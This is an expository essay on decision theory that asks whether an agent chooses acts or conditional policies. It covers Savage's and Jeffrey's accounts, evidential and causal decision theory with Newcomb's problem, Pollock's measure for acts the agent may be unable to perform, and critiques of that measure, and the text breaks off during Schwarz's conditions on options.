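# What a decision theory selects: acts or conditional policies

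## What goes into a decision theory and what comes out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians mostly agree that the agent should take whichever option has the highest expected utility. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, says this rule needs probabilities, utilities and a set of options. Philosophers have written a great deal about probabilities and utilities but much less about options, and it is not obvious what sort of thing an option is.

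In a case from Pollock's *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), someone decides to go to the cinema rather than stay at home with a book. She can only get there by bus, and because there is talk of a strike, she thinks it 50% likely that no buses are running. She might have selected going to the cinema, though she may turn out to be unable to do that. Or she might have selected only trying to go, or going if the bus runs, which is roughly the answer Pollock defends. People don't usually separate these in ordinary talk, but they have different expected utilities.

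### Expected utility

An *option* is whatever a decision theory compares and selects. An *act* is something the agent does, under an ordinary description such as going to the cinema, and whether options are acts is the matter in dispute. Each option has possible *outcomes*, which exclude one another and between them cover every way things could turn out. The agent has a *credence* in each outcome (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) and assigns each a *utility*, a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an option $A$ is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with her credences as the weights:

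$$EU(A) = \sum_O U(O)\cdot Cr(O \mid A)$$

Here $Cr(O \mid A)$ is her credence in the outcome $O$ on the supposition that she takes $A$.

To put invented numbers on the cinema case, let the film be worth 10 to her, the book 6, and a pointless walk to the bus stop and back −2. If her options are setting out for the cinema and staying in, then

$$EU(\text{set out}) = 0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot (-2) = 4, \qquad EU(\text{stay in}) = 6,$$

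and she should stay in.

If we instead describe the first option as *going* to the cinema, the formula averages over the outcomes she might get by going. She sees the film in all of them, so the answer is 10 and she should go. The strike no longer affects the calculation, which is why Pollock objects to applying the formula to ordinary acts.

For a third calculation, suppose the local radio will announce, before she has to leave, whether the buses are running. She could then adopt the rule "take the bus if the radio reports that it is running, and otherwise read", which is worth $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 6 = 8$. This also beats staying in, and this time the calculation includes the possibility of a strike.

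### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The classical texts offer two accounts of what the $A$ in the formula stands for. The older is that of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book first appeared in 1954. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, starts from *states* of the world, descriptions that leave out nothing relevant, and *consequences*, which are whatever may happen to the person. An act is then a function that attaches a consequence to each state. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten:

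| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act, and in the theory an act is defined entirely by its row. Savage treated two acts as the same if they had the same consequences in every state.

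The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the division between acts and states. *Decision* represents options as propositions, and a choice as a decision to make some proposition true. The value of an option is the agent's expected utility conditional on that proposition, which Jeffrey calls its desirability. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) compares Savage's and Jeffrey's accounts using the example of a walker who finds a shrub and wonders whether to eat a berry from it. The berry is probably a blueberry but could be a poisonous tutsan. For Savage, the option is a function that yields a pleasant snack in the blueberry states and something nastier in the tutsan states. For Jeffrey, it is the proposition that the walker eats a berry from the shrub, which leaves open what kind of berry it is.

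The choice of account makes little difference for the berry, but it affects how the agent herself is represented. Savage's states describe only what lies outside her control, so she has credences about the egg but none about what she will do with it. In Jeffrey's account, propositions about her own conduct belong to the same space as propositions about the weather, and she can have credences about both. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours Jeffrey's account here, on the grounds that an agent is part of the world it has beliefs about. The post also objects that Savage's axioms require preferences over every function from states to consequences, including absurd ones, such as an act that brings on a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

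On Jeffrey's account, any proposition can have a desirability, including that tomorrow will be sunny, so somebody still has to specify which propositions are up to the agent. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that this requires a causal judgment, and Jeffrey had hoped to do without those.

### From acts to policies

In one row of Savage's table, the cook does the same thing in both columns, which is to break the egg into the bowl. The row looks conditional because the outcome depends on the egg. The cook gets a six-egg omelet if it is good and a ruined bowl if it is rotten.

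A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe, whereas a Savage act assigns a consequence to each state. The saucer row implicitly describes a policy, because to get those consequences the cook has to look at the egg, then tip it into the bowl if it is good and throw it out if it is rotten.

Savage had terms for this. *Basic acts* are the ones available without any observation, and a *derived act* assigns one basic act to each possible result of an observation. If $\pi$ is such a rule, $o(s)$ is what the agent observes in state $s$, and $f_a(s)$ is the consequence of basic act $a$ in that state, then the consequence of following the rule is

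$$f_\pi(s) = f_{\pi(o(s))}(s).$$

We find what she would see in that state, look up the act the rule prescribes for that observation, and read off the result.

In Savage's worked example, a shopper can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes. Their quality is poor, fair or excellent, with credences 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. One pound is worth −1, 1 or 3 respectively, for an expected utility of 1, and no other amount does better. If the shopper can learn the quality before buying, there are 64 policies, since she has four amounts to choose from for each of three possible findings. On Savage's figures, the best policy is to buy nothing if the grapes are poor, one pound if they are fair (worth 1) and three pounds if they are excellent (worth 6). Its expected utility is $\tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 6 = 2$, so the observation doubles the best achievable expected utility. In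 Savage's setting, the observation could not have lowered it, because the shopper is free to ignore what she learns.

The distinction is easy to lose because $f_\pi$ is also a function from states to consequences, so a policy can be a row in the table like any act. Savage deliberately included policies this way. If a ruined omelet would raise the further question of what to have for breakfast, he would replace "break into bowl" with several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast in case of disaster. He proposed that choosing a whole plan should count as a single decision, though he thought this "utterly ridiculous" if applied to a whole life, and beyond human powers even for a picnic or a game of chess. The mathematics works either way, and the finished table doesn't show whether a row is something to do now or a rule for later.

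### Being able to act, and knowing enough to

"Go if the bus runs" contains a condition, but not obviously the kind that a policy contains. Whether the bus runs determines whether she *can* go, whereas a strike announcement on the radio is something she has or hasn't *observed* by the time she acts. Neither fact determines the other, since the buses may be running while the radio is silent, or the radio may report a normal service when no bus comes.

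They also limit her differently. A policy can only distinguish cases that the agent can tell apart, so a shopper who cannot judge grapes cannot follow the rule "three pounds if they are excellent". A strike, by contrast, keeps her from the cinema whether or not she has heard about it. So the phrase can be read as an instruction, which she follows by checking on the bus first, or just as a description of what her decision will achieve.

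In what Jeffrey calls a mixed option, the agent chooses to do one thing if some proposition $C$ is true and another if it is false. Jeffrey sets her credence that she will do the first thing, given $C$, near 1 but not at 1, because she may be wrong about whether $C$ is true, bungle the act, or revise her decision in the meantime. Being wrong about $C$ is a failure of observation and bungling the act is a failure of ability, but revising her decision is neither.

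### Evidential and causal decision theory

Savage's and Jeffrey's accounts are ways of writing down a decision problem. How to choose once the problem is written down is a separate dispute, and the answer depends on how we interpret "on the supposition that she takes $A$".

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have more fun if she doesn't study. She overlooks that studying affects whether she passes. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% without, passing and failing must be weighted differently for the two options. On the textbook's utilities, studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Everybody agrees about this case, but they disagree about acts that are *evidence* for a good state of the world without helping to bring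 it about.

Let the $K$s be the possible ways things stand in all the relevant respects that the agent cannot influence. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) values an option by what to expect on learning that it is chosen:

$$EU_{E}(A) = \sum_K Cr(K \mid A)\cdot U(A \wedge K)$$

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) values it by what choosing it would bring about:

$$EU_{C}(A) = \sum_K Cr(K)\cdot U(A \wedge K)$$

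The formulas differ only in whether the credence in $K$ is conditional on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several other formulations of CDT. One, from Robert Stalnaker, uses the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent performed the act. The formulations give equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

Newcomb's problem is the standard case used to separate EDT from CDT. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted the agent would take that box alone.

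| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say the agent is 95% confident in the forecast, whichever way she chooses, and values money in proportion to its amount. EDT gives

$$EU_E(\text{one}) = 0.95\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 = 950{,}000,$$
$$EU_E(\text{both}) = 0.05\cdot 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.95\cdot 1{,}000 = 51{,}000,$$

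and so recommends one box. The predictor need not be anything like that good, as it happens: any reliability above 50.05% is enough. For CDT the contents of the opaque box are among the things the agent cannot influence. If $p$ is her credence that the million is there, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and both are worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both comes out $1,000 ahead whatever $p$ is.

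One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and that the aim was to get as much money as possible. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky in what the predictor offered them, and that each left $1,000 behind. The textbook adds that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to end up richer would tell her to take both boxes whatever it contained, so she has reason to take both even without the friend's advice. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

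What the agent will have observed also matters here. In one of the textbook's exercises, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000, and EDT recommends paying. Once she had seen the contents, both EDT and CDT would recommend taking both boxes, because her choice would no longer be evidence about what was in the opaque one. Before the reveal, she should therefore expect to take both boxes if she refuses to pay, which is worth about 51,000 to her (if the 95% still holds). Paying and taking one box is worth 850,000. EDT therefore has her pay to stay ignorant, which never makes sense for Savage's shopper, because the grapes were not picked by someone who had predicted what the shopper would do on seeing them.

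CDT's verdict also depends on whether the agent is choosing a disposition or an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, if there is time to do so before the prediction, and still hold that taking both boxes is rational once they are in front of the agent.

### What goes missing without a list of options

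None of these formulas determines which options an agent has. Hedden's example is the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It has a very high expected utility, probably higher than anything the reader could do this afternoon, but there is no sense in which anyone ought now to bring it about. It isn't an option, and we can't learn that by calculating its expected utility. Schwarz makes the corresponding point about prediction. Even someone who knew all of a rational agent's credences and utilities couldn't predict what the agent would do without also knowing the agent's options.

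Pollock found that some decision theorists were untroubled by this. They regarded the theory as abstract mathematics that ranks "actions" of some kind, with a further theory needed to specify what those are. Pollock did not object to that reading, but observed that the mathematics alone is then not a theory of rational choice, because it yields no concrete prescriptions. The gap does no harm at a roulette table, where the rules of the game list the bets, but the woman with the bus to catch has no such list. With the same credences and tastes, she should leave the house if her option is going to the cinema, at 10 against 6, and stay in if it is setting out for the bus stop, at 4 against 6.

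## Pollock's argument that the agent chooses a conditional policy

The expected utility of *going* to the cinema does not account for the bus strike. Pollock attributes this to an assumption he calls *action omnipotence*, that an agent can certainly perform any act she selects. If this were true, she could safely pick the act with the highest expected utility. He argues that success is never certain, even with very simple acts, so either acts must be scored differently or the theory must rank something other than acts. By the end of the paper, these two changes turn out to be equivalent.

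The strike causes trouble whether the probabilities are evidential or causal, so Pollock leaves the kind of probability open ($\Pr$ in the formulas can be either) and takes the list of alternatives as given. His argument doesn't involve Newcomb's problem.

Pollock gives another example, in which the act is much simpler than going to the cinema. Someone offers the agent $10 for wiggling her left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling the right one, and she has to choose now. Her right finger is paralysed, and she doesn't know whether the paralysis will have worn off by then. Wiggling the left finger has an expected utility of 10 and wiggling the right has 100, however small the chance that she will be able to move the right one. Under the usual rule she should therefore choose the right finger, even if that chance is one in a thousand and her expected payoff is only ten cents.

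### Looking for an act that cannot fail

Practical decision analysts have a standard fix for this. They redescribe the problem as a choice between *trying* to go and staying in, which moves the uncertainty out of the act and into its consequences. Pollock doesn't object, but he points out that the theory then covers only acts that are *infallibly performable*, which he defines by two conditions:

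$$\Pr(A \mid \text{try } A) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(\text{can try } A) = 1.$$

An act can therefore fail to qualify because the agent might try and not succeed, or might not be able to try. Some Bayesians hold that only necessary truths have probability 1, so they must conclude that no act qualifies. Everyone else has to examine candidates. Pollock knew of none in print, so he collected his from conversation and his own earlier views.

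Limiting the agent's options to the simplest things people do does not rule out failure. Philosophers of action call a performance *basic* if the agent does not do it by doing something else. Someone makes coffee by filling the pot, turning it on and pouring, and she fills the pot by lifting it and holding it under the tap, but she normally raises her arm without doing anything else to raise it. When we deliberate, however, we choose a *type* of act, and basicness belongs to particular performances. Wiggling a finger is usually basic, but a person with a paralysed finger can wiggle it with her other hand, and that performance is not basic. So no type of bodily act is basic in all its instances. Some types, such as wiggling a finger, can have basic instances, but an agent can still fail to perform an act of such a type, as in the $100 example.

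Decisions looked more promising. Henry Kyburg suggested them to Pollock, who had proposed something similar in 1995. By 2002 Pollock was no longer sure that people can always decide, because a colleague had asked him whether an addicted smoker can really decide to stop or only pay lip service to stopping. He gives more weight to the fact that deciding has consequences of its own. If he decided to run for Congress, his wife might be angry and he might feel guilty. If he ran, she might get excited and he might see that it was the right thing to do. It then seems wrong to judge running for Congress by the results of deciding to run. People also fail to do things they have decided to do. He might decide to go to the grocery store, then get distracted all afternoon and never go, without having changed his mind. The likelihood of this lowers the expected utility of *deciding* to go, but he thinks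 it has no bearing on whether he should go.

The Congress example is not decisive. A quarrel with one's wife is a real drawback, and anyone considering a candidacy would presumably want to count it, even if the decision causes it rather than the campaign. Other philosophers have continued to defend treating decisions as options.

Pollock had also once thought that agents choose among tryings. This view handles the case of the two fingers. If the left finger is sure to move when she tries to move it, trying is worth $10. Trying to move the right is worth $100 times the chance that it moves, so she should try the right if that chance is above 0.1. He changed his mind because of cases where a person apparently cannot try. In his example, he shows someone a wooden block, burns it up in an incinerator, and then asks her to paint it red. She can't paint it, and in his view nothing she could do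 would count as trying to.

She can't try to paint the block because she believes it has burnt, whether or not it has. If he had only tricked her into thinking he had burnt it, another person could paint it but she still couldn't try. And if the block really has burnt, but she thinks it is sitting in front of paint sprayers, she can try to paint it by throwing the switch. Pollock adds more ordinary obstacles. To try to do something complicated is to try to carry out a plan for it, so a person may be unable to try because she has no plan when the time comes, or no paint, or no idea which block in the pile is the right one. She has to decide before she acts, if only by seconds, and even if she knew her present state of mind perfectly, she wouldn't know from that what she will be able to try when the time comes.

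Pollock returns to the argument in his later book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), where he adds willing to the candidates for infallible acts but still gives up on such acts.

### Building the measure

Pollock therefore keeps ordinary acts among the options and changes the quantity that the agent maximises. His terms are confusing, because he uses "expected-value" ($EV$) for standard expected utility and "expected-utility" for his new quantity. We can call the new quantity Pollock's measure, or $M$. He reaches it through a series of drafts.

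The obvious correction is to discount the act by the chance of succeeding at it:

$$EV(A)\cdot \Pr(A \mid \text{try } A).$$

This ignores what the agent loses when an attempt fails. In Pollock's example, an agent tries to move a boulder by heaving on a pry bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving the boulder is worth 10, that heaving has a value of −6 whether or not the boulder moves, and that the chance of success is one half. The draft gives $(10-6)\cdot 0.5 = 2$, so moving the boulder looks worth attempting. But the agent gains 4 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −1. Evaluating the attempt itself, $EV(\text{try } A)$, gives this figure because it counts the losses and side effects of trying along with the benefits of success.

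But she may not get to try. In a war game, a player plans to attack with an airplane which the opponent may destroy first, and the likelihood of this clearly matters when the player compares the plan with other ways of attacking. So the next draft is

$$EV(\text{try } A)\cdot \Pr(\text{can try } A).$$

To show what is wrong with this, Pollock imagines someone who will get $10 whatever she does. Doing $A$ would bring her another $10. She has a 50% chance of being able to try $A$, and will succeed if she tries. Doing $B$ would bring her an extra $1, and she can certainly do it. She should go for $A$, since a 50% chance of an extra $10 is better than a certain extra $1. But the draft ranks $B$ above $A$, because it gives $20 \cdot 0.5 = 10$ for $A$ and $11 \cdot 1 = 11$ for $B$. It multiplies the guaranteed $10 by 0.5 too, as if she would lose that money if she were unable to try $A$.

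The discount should apply only to what the act adds. Let $nil$ be performing none of the listed alternatives. It need not be listed itself, because it serves as a baseline. Subtracting $EV(nil)$ before discounting gives the correct values, $0.5\cdot(20-10) = 5$ for $A$ and $1\cdot(11-10) = 1$ for $B$.

An example shows that one more correction is needed. A woman with no money has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery whose prize is a single $20 bill. Let $A$ be holding a $20 bill and rotating it through 360 degrees, which takes no effort and achieves nothing. She must have a bill to try this, so $EV(\text{try } A)$ is $20. $EV(nil)$ is close to zero, because she will almost certainly have no bill. The difference is nearly $20, and it comes entirely from having won. Discounting it by the one-in-a-million chance leaves it tiny but positive, so rotating the bill still ranks above doing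 nothing, and would even if it were a dollar's worth of trouble.

The remedy is to make the same assumption on both sides of the subtraction. If she is able to rotate a bill, she has $20 whether she rotates it or not, and the difference is zero. Pollock's final definition is

$$M(A) = \Pr(\text{can try } A)\cdot\big[\,EV(\text{try } A) - EV(nil \mid \text{can try } A)\,\big],$$

with $M(A) = 0$ if she certainly cannot try. The bracket is what an attempt adds in the cases where she can make one, and the factor in front is how likely those cases are.

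### From the measure to a policy

Pollock concedes that this looks ad hoc, since he has adjusted it to fit one example after another. His justification is that the same formula comes out of a different question, namely how much a certain kind of *conditional policy* is worth. Let $P$ be a condition that is settled before the time for $A$. The policy "$A$ if $P$" is to do $A$ if $P$ is true, and otherwise none of the alternatives. A driver makes a conditional decision of this sort when she works out which route to take if she meets roadworks. The probability of an outcome $O$ under the policy is

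$$\Pr\nolimits_{A \text{ if } P}(O) = \Pr(P)\cdot\Pr(O \mid P \wedge A) + \Pr(\neg P)\cdot\Pr(O \mid \neg P \wedge nil),$$

and the value of the policy is the average utility of the outcomes with those probabilities as weights:

$$EV(A \text{ if } P) = \sum_O U(O)\cdot \Pr\nolimits_{A \text{ if } P}(O).$$

This is easy to confuse with the conditional expected value $EV(A \mid P) = \sum_O U(O)\cdot\Pr(O \mid P \wedge A)$, which is what $A$ is worth assuming $P$ is true. In the example with the guaranteed $10, trying $A$ is worth $20 assuming she can try. The policy of trying $A$ if she can is worth $0.5\cdot 20 + 0.5\cdot 10 = 15$ dollars, because it also covers the cases where she can't.

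Pollock's Theorem 1 states how the two quantities are related. We substitute the policy's probabilities into its value and separate the sum into two:

$$\begin{aligned}
EV(A \text{ if } P) &= \sum_O U(O)\,\big[\Pr(P)\Pr(O \mid P \wedge A) + \Pr(\neg P)\Pr(O \mid \neg P \wedge nil)\big]\\
&= \Pr(P)\sum_O U(O)\Pr(O \mid P \wedge A) + \Pr(\neg P)\sum_O U(O)\Pr(O \mid \neg P \wedge nil)\\
&= \Pr(P)\,EV(A \mid P) + \Pr(\neg P)\,EV(nil \mid \neg P).
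\end{aligned}$$

Now take marginal values, meaning the amount by which something improves on doing nothing. For an act given $P$, this is $MEV(A \mid P) = EV(A \mid P) - EV(nil \mid P)$. For a policy, it is $MEV(A \text{ if } P) = EV(A \text{ if } P) - EV(nil \text{ if } P)$, where "$nil$ if $P$" just amounts to doing nothing either way. Theorem 3 follows if we apply Theorem 1 to both terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
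MEV(A \text{ if } P) &= \Pr(P)EV(A \mid P) + \Pr(\neg P)EV(nil \mid \neg P)\\
&\quad - \Pr(P)EV(nil \mid P) - \Pr(\neg P)EV(nil \mid \neg P)\\
&= \Pr(P)\,\big[EV(A \mid P) - EV(nil \mid P)\big]\\
&= \Pr(P)\cdot MEV(A \mid P).
\end{aligned}$$

The terms for $\neg P$ cancel, because the policy and the baseline prescribe the same thing when $P$ is false.

For Theorem 4, put "try $A$" in place of $A$ and "can try $A$" in place of $P$. Anyone who tries must have been able to try, so $EV(\text{try } A \mid \text{can try } A)$ is simply $EV(\text{try } A)$, and what remains is the definition of the measure:

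$$M(A) = MEV(\text{try } A \text{ if can try } A).$$

Theorem 5 extends the comparison from marginal values to total ones. If every policy has the same baseline, subtracting it does not change their order, so one act beats another on Pollock's measure exactly when the policy of trying the first if possible has a higher expected value than the policy of trying the second if possible. In the running example, the policies are worth $15 and $11, and subtracting the guaranteed $10 gives the earlier marginal values of $5 and $1.

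Pollock concludes that choosing an act amounts to adopting a policy of this form. Someone who decides to go to the cinema can't ensure that she will go, or even that she will try, so she has decided to try if she can. The old rule of maximising expected utility can then stay unchanged, provided it ranks conditional policies rather than acts.

The step to Theorem 5 has a small gap. It requires "$nil$ if $P$" to have the same value as plain $nil$ for every $P$. The first value weights the cases by $\Pr(P)$, while the second weights them by $\Pr(P \mid nil)$ if we read the probabilities evidentially. These weights differ if doing nothing is evidence that the agent was unable to try. For example, if half of a group can try something and half of those do, only a third of the people who do nothing could have tried. With causal probabilities the gap closes, because whether the agent can try is already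 settled when she acts, and her act cannot change it.

*The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003) uses the airplane example to explain why using causal probabilities requires a change elsewhere in the measure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that earlier raids have crippled the enemy's air force. If they have, the airplane is safe, and if not, the enemy has an even chance of destroying it. An attack succeeds 90% of the time against a crippled enemy and 30% otherwise. (Again the numbers are invented.) Given what the player believes now, an attack has a 60% chance of success. But if the airplane is still there when the time comes, the probability that the enemy is crippled rises to two in three, and the chance of success to 70%. The 75% chance of having an airplane should be multiplied by this 70%, so the causal version of the measure uses $EV(\text{try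 } A \mid \text{can try } A)$ in the bracket. The evidential version makes this adjustment automatically, because learning that she tries includes learning that she could.

### Whether people can always try

If people could always try, $\Pr(\text{can try } A)$ would always be 1, Pollock's measure would give the same ranking as $EV(\text{try } A)$, and the conditional in the policy would make no difference. Much of Pollock's argument therefore depends on the incinerated block being a case where the agent cannot try.

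Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, reject the principle they find behind Pollock's argument, that a person can try to do only what she believes she might succeed in doing. Someone certain that a brick wall won't fall can still try to push it over, for exercise or to demonstrate its strength. A critic might object that she is only pretending to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that a demonstration to the shareholders of a wall-building company would then be a fraud, since nobody learns anything about a wall from a person who pretends to push it. They accept that people often say they can't even try something, such as lifting a rock while staying completely still, but they think these people just haven't thought of a way to try. Asked to lift the rock with their minds, most people manage an attempt, typically by staring at it and scrunching up their faces.

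The same could presumably be done with the block. This depends on a generous use of "try", as Holguín and Lederman acknowledge. In their sense, a person who trained and bought tickets to Nepal before a pandemic cancelled her trip has tried to climb Everest. They don't claim that people can always try, even in this sense. A chip implanted by a neuroscientist might kill someone the moment she is about to try, and a person can't try to prove that a certain number is prime if it has more digits than the universe has atoms and she has no way of thinking about it. They defend the claim that whoever tries to try thereby tries, which matters more for the proposal that options are tryings. So Pollock's block may well be a bad example, but his second condition on infallible acts can still fail.

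Pollock's examples are also not fully consistent. He says that the player whose airplane is gone cannot try to attack with it. But his account of the paint sprayers implies that a player who hasn't heard about the loss can try, by ordering the attack.

An act often gets the same score whether we say that something prevents the attempt or causes it to fail. This is so when a failed attempt leaves things as they would have been anyway. If the airplane is lost, for example, the attack adds nothing under either description, and if the airplane is there, the attack adds its full value. Our cinema-goer's film likewise gets the same score whether a strike stops her from trying or makes her try in vain with no harm done. Adam Morton, reviewing *Thinking about Acting*, notes that "try" is a subtle and ambiguous word, and that Pollock argues that at least some of its ambiguities make no difference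 when we compare the values of acts. The distinction does matter when a failed attempt leaves the agent worse off, because the policy "try if you can" spares her that harm only in the cases that count as being unable to try.

### Adopting the policy and keeping to it

If acts are unsuitable as options because agents can fail at them, we should ask whether agents can fail at policies.

Agents can apparently fail to adopt a conditional policy. If an addicted smoker may be unable to decide to stop, she may also be unable to adopt the policy of trying to stop if she can, because on Pollock's account deciding to stop amounts to adopting that policy. The factor $\Pr(\text{can try } A)$ doesn't cover this, since it concerns what she will be able to do later, not what she can decide now. In a doctoral thesis, Mullen (2018) considers agents who are unsure of their own ability to decide. To accommodate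 them, Mullen treats options as counterfactuals as well as decisions, so an option is no longer like an action.

Agents can also adopt a policy and not follow it. The man who meant to go to the grocery store could have tried at any time that afternoon but never did, so he broke the policy of trying if he could. Conditional policies therefore fail the same standard of infallibility that ruled out basic acts and tryings.

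An agent is nearly always able to comply with the conditional policy "try $A$ if you can try $A$", though she isn't certain to. If she can try, she complies by trying, and if she can't, the policy requires only that she do none of the alternatives, which usually takes no skill. So she can't breach the policy just by being unable to try $A$, but she can through distraction, forgetfulness or second thoughts. Pollock would say that these don't count against choosing the policy, as in the grocery store example. That seems right for many errands, since expecting to forget is a weak reason not to plan to buy food. It is less convincing when someone else is relying on the result. A person who expects to be distracted all afternoon has some reason not to agree to collect a neighbour's medicine.

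The condition in the policy also matters. An agent can follow "try if you can try" without first finding out whether she can, because she can just set about it. To follow "go if the bus is running, otherwise read", she needs to learn about the bus in time to use the information. Pollock's 2003 paper extends the account to plans that branch, and the branch the agent takes depends on what she believes when she reaches that point. For example, a driver will go one way if she believes the road is under construction and another way if she doesn't.

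### When there is something else to do

The words "and otherwise none of the alternatives" cause the more serious difficulty. In the cinema example, the film is worth 10, the book 6 and doing nothing 0, and there is a 50% chance that she will be able to go.

| Policy | Can go | Cannot go | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Go if you can, otherwise do nothing | 10 | 0 | 5 |
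| Go if you can, otherwise read | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Pollock's measure gives the film a value of 5 and the book a value of 6, so it implies that the agent should stay in and read. But if a strike keeps her at home, she can still read the book. Nobody who decides to see a film thinks she has also decided to do nothing if there is no bus.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let the act she may be unable to do be worth $a$, the sure alternative $b$, and the chance of being able $p$. On Pollock's measure, the uncertain act wins if $pa > b$. If she can fall back on the alternative at no cost, aiming for the uncertain act wins if

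$$pa + (1-p)\,b > b,$$

which simplifies to $a > b$ for any $p$ above zero. The probability has dropped out. She should aim for the cinema because she prefers films to books, which is just what the naive calculation recommended, and the strike affects only how good an evening she can expect. Pollock thought it obvious that the 50% chance was relevant to her decision. With a free fallback it isn't.

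It becomes relevant if a failed attempt spoils the alternative. If finding no bus leaves her worse off by $c$ before she can get back to her book, she should set out only if $p(a-b) > (1-p)c$, which here means that $c$ must be less than 4. If choosing one option rules the other out altogether, Pollock's discount is right without any change. This is true of the offer about the fingers, because she has to choose now, and if she picks the right finger and it won't move, she can't claim the $10 instead. So although the two examples look alike, only the one about the fingers supports the formula.

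Pollock knew about richer policies. A footnote mentions the form "Do A if P and do B if ~P" and says that the simple form is all the present discussion needs. He handles some of the generalisations in *Causal probability*, another paper of 2002, where his definitions allow an agent to evaluate policies with contingent plans. The formula is easy to extend, because $B$ just takes the place of $nil$ in Theorem 1:

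$$EV(A \text{ if } P, \text{ otherwise } B) = \Pr(P)\,EV(A \mid P) + \Pr(\neg P)\,EV(B \mid \neg P).$$

So the objection counts against the claim that choosing an act is the same as adopting the policy "try $A$ if you can, and otherwise nothing". It also counts against using the measure to choose between the film and the book, the problem the paper began with. It doesn't count against the general idea that the agent chooses a policy.

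The baseline causes a further problem because what counts as "nothing" depends on which options are listed. Suppose she will watch television, worth 4 to her, if she neither goes out nor reads. With only the film and the book listed, $nil$ is worth 4. The film scores $0.5\cdot(10-4) = 3$ and the book $6-4 = 2$, so the film wins. If she adds television to the list, doing none of the three means staring at the wall, worth 0. The scores become 5 for the film, 6 for the book and 4 for television. The book now wins, even though she only added her existing fallback to the list and didn't choose it. The policy "go if you can, otherwise watch television" states the fallback explicitly, so its value is 7 on either list.

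Savage and most other classical authors derive the rule of maximising expected utility from axioms about preference. Pollock says it would take a careful examination to find out whether those axioms are still reasonable once conditional policies replace acts, but he does not attempt one. Savage's axioms assume a single ordering of the acts that doesn't depend on which of them are available, and the television example shows that Pollock's measure doesn't supply one unless the list of options stays fixed. Policies that name their fallback would avoid that conflict, though the other axioms would still need checking.

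Richer policies also mean more work for the agent, and Morton wonders whether the agents in *Thinking about Acting* already have too much to do. By then Pollock was arguing that people should evaluate whole plans rather than single acts, and he meant his theory for agents with limited memory and computing power. An agent who allows for not knowing what she will be able to do has a harder calculation than one who assumes that she can do anything, and the extra work might overwhelm the limited capacities that made her uncertain. Morton admits that this objection is unfair in several ways, partly because Pollock argues at each stage that the work is manageable. His main complaint is that Pollock gives no reason for calculating carefully about particular acts while scrutinizing the large plans that guide them much less. Morton also suspects that procedures that use less memory and computing power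 tend to produce more mistakes, because they can still be hard to carry out correctly. He separates procedures that would solve our problems if we followed them from procedures that we can benefit from *trying* to follow, and thinks that Pollock was offering the first kind. Pollock's own case for $EV(\text{try } A)$ over $EV(A)$ seems to favour the second.

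## Options as tryings, decisions or control states

For Pollock, the agent still chooses an ordinary act, such as going to the cinema, but she chooses to do it only if she can. Another approach keeps the choice unconditional and changes what she chooses. Depending on the version, she selects trying to go, deciding to go, or whatever brain state sets her legs moving. Being stopped by a bus strike is then one possible outcome of her choice, and the usual formula can average over it.

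Pollock rejected tryings and decisions as options because people can fail at those too. Schwarz thinks the idea that options are tryings or decisions is nearly right, but reaches it by first asking what conditions any set of options must meet.

### Conditions on a list of options

A hiker at a junction turns left or right depending on her beliefs and desires, which lead to a decision and then to the turn, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants. To define what an agent can do, Schwarz calls a decision *available* if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it, and says that she can do something if an available decision would bring it about.

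Options are propositions, as in Jeffrey's account, and three conditions connect them with what the agent can do. *Ability* requires that a proposition is an option only if some available decision would make it true, so the hiker does not have the option of lifting off into the sky. *Cover* requires that, for anything she can make true, choosing some option would make it true. A list that left out the right turn would fail this condition. *Maximality* requires that no option entails another, which keeps "raise a hand" off a list that already has "raise the left hand".

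We still need to say how an act should be described. The walker's berry is in fact a blueberry, so she can make it true that she eats a blueberry. But her credence that she'll be poisoned, given that she eats a blueberry, is about zero. If eating a blueberry were an option, it could have the highest expected utility even when she was nearly sure that the shrub was a poisonous tutsan. This description includes something she doesn't know. "She eats something" is too general, since it doesn't distinguish the berry from the cracker in her bag.

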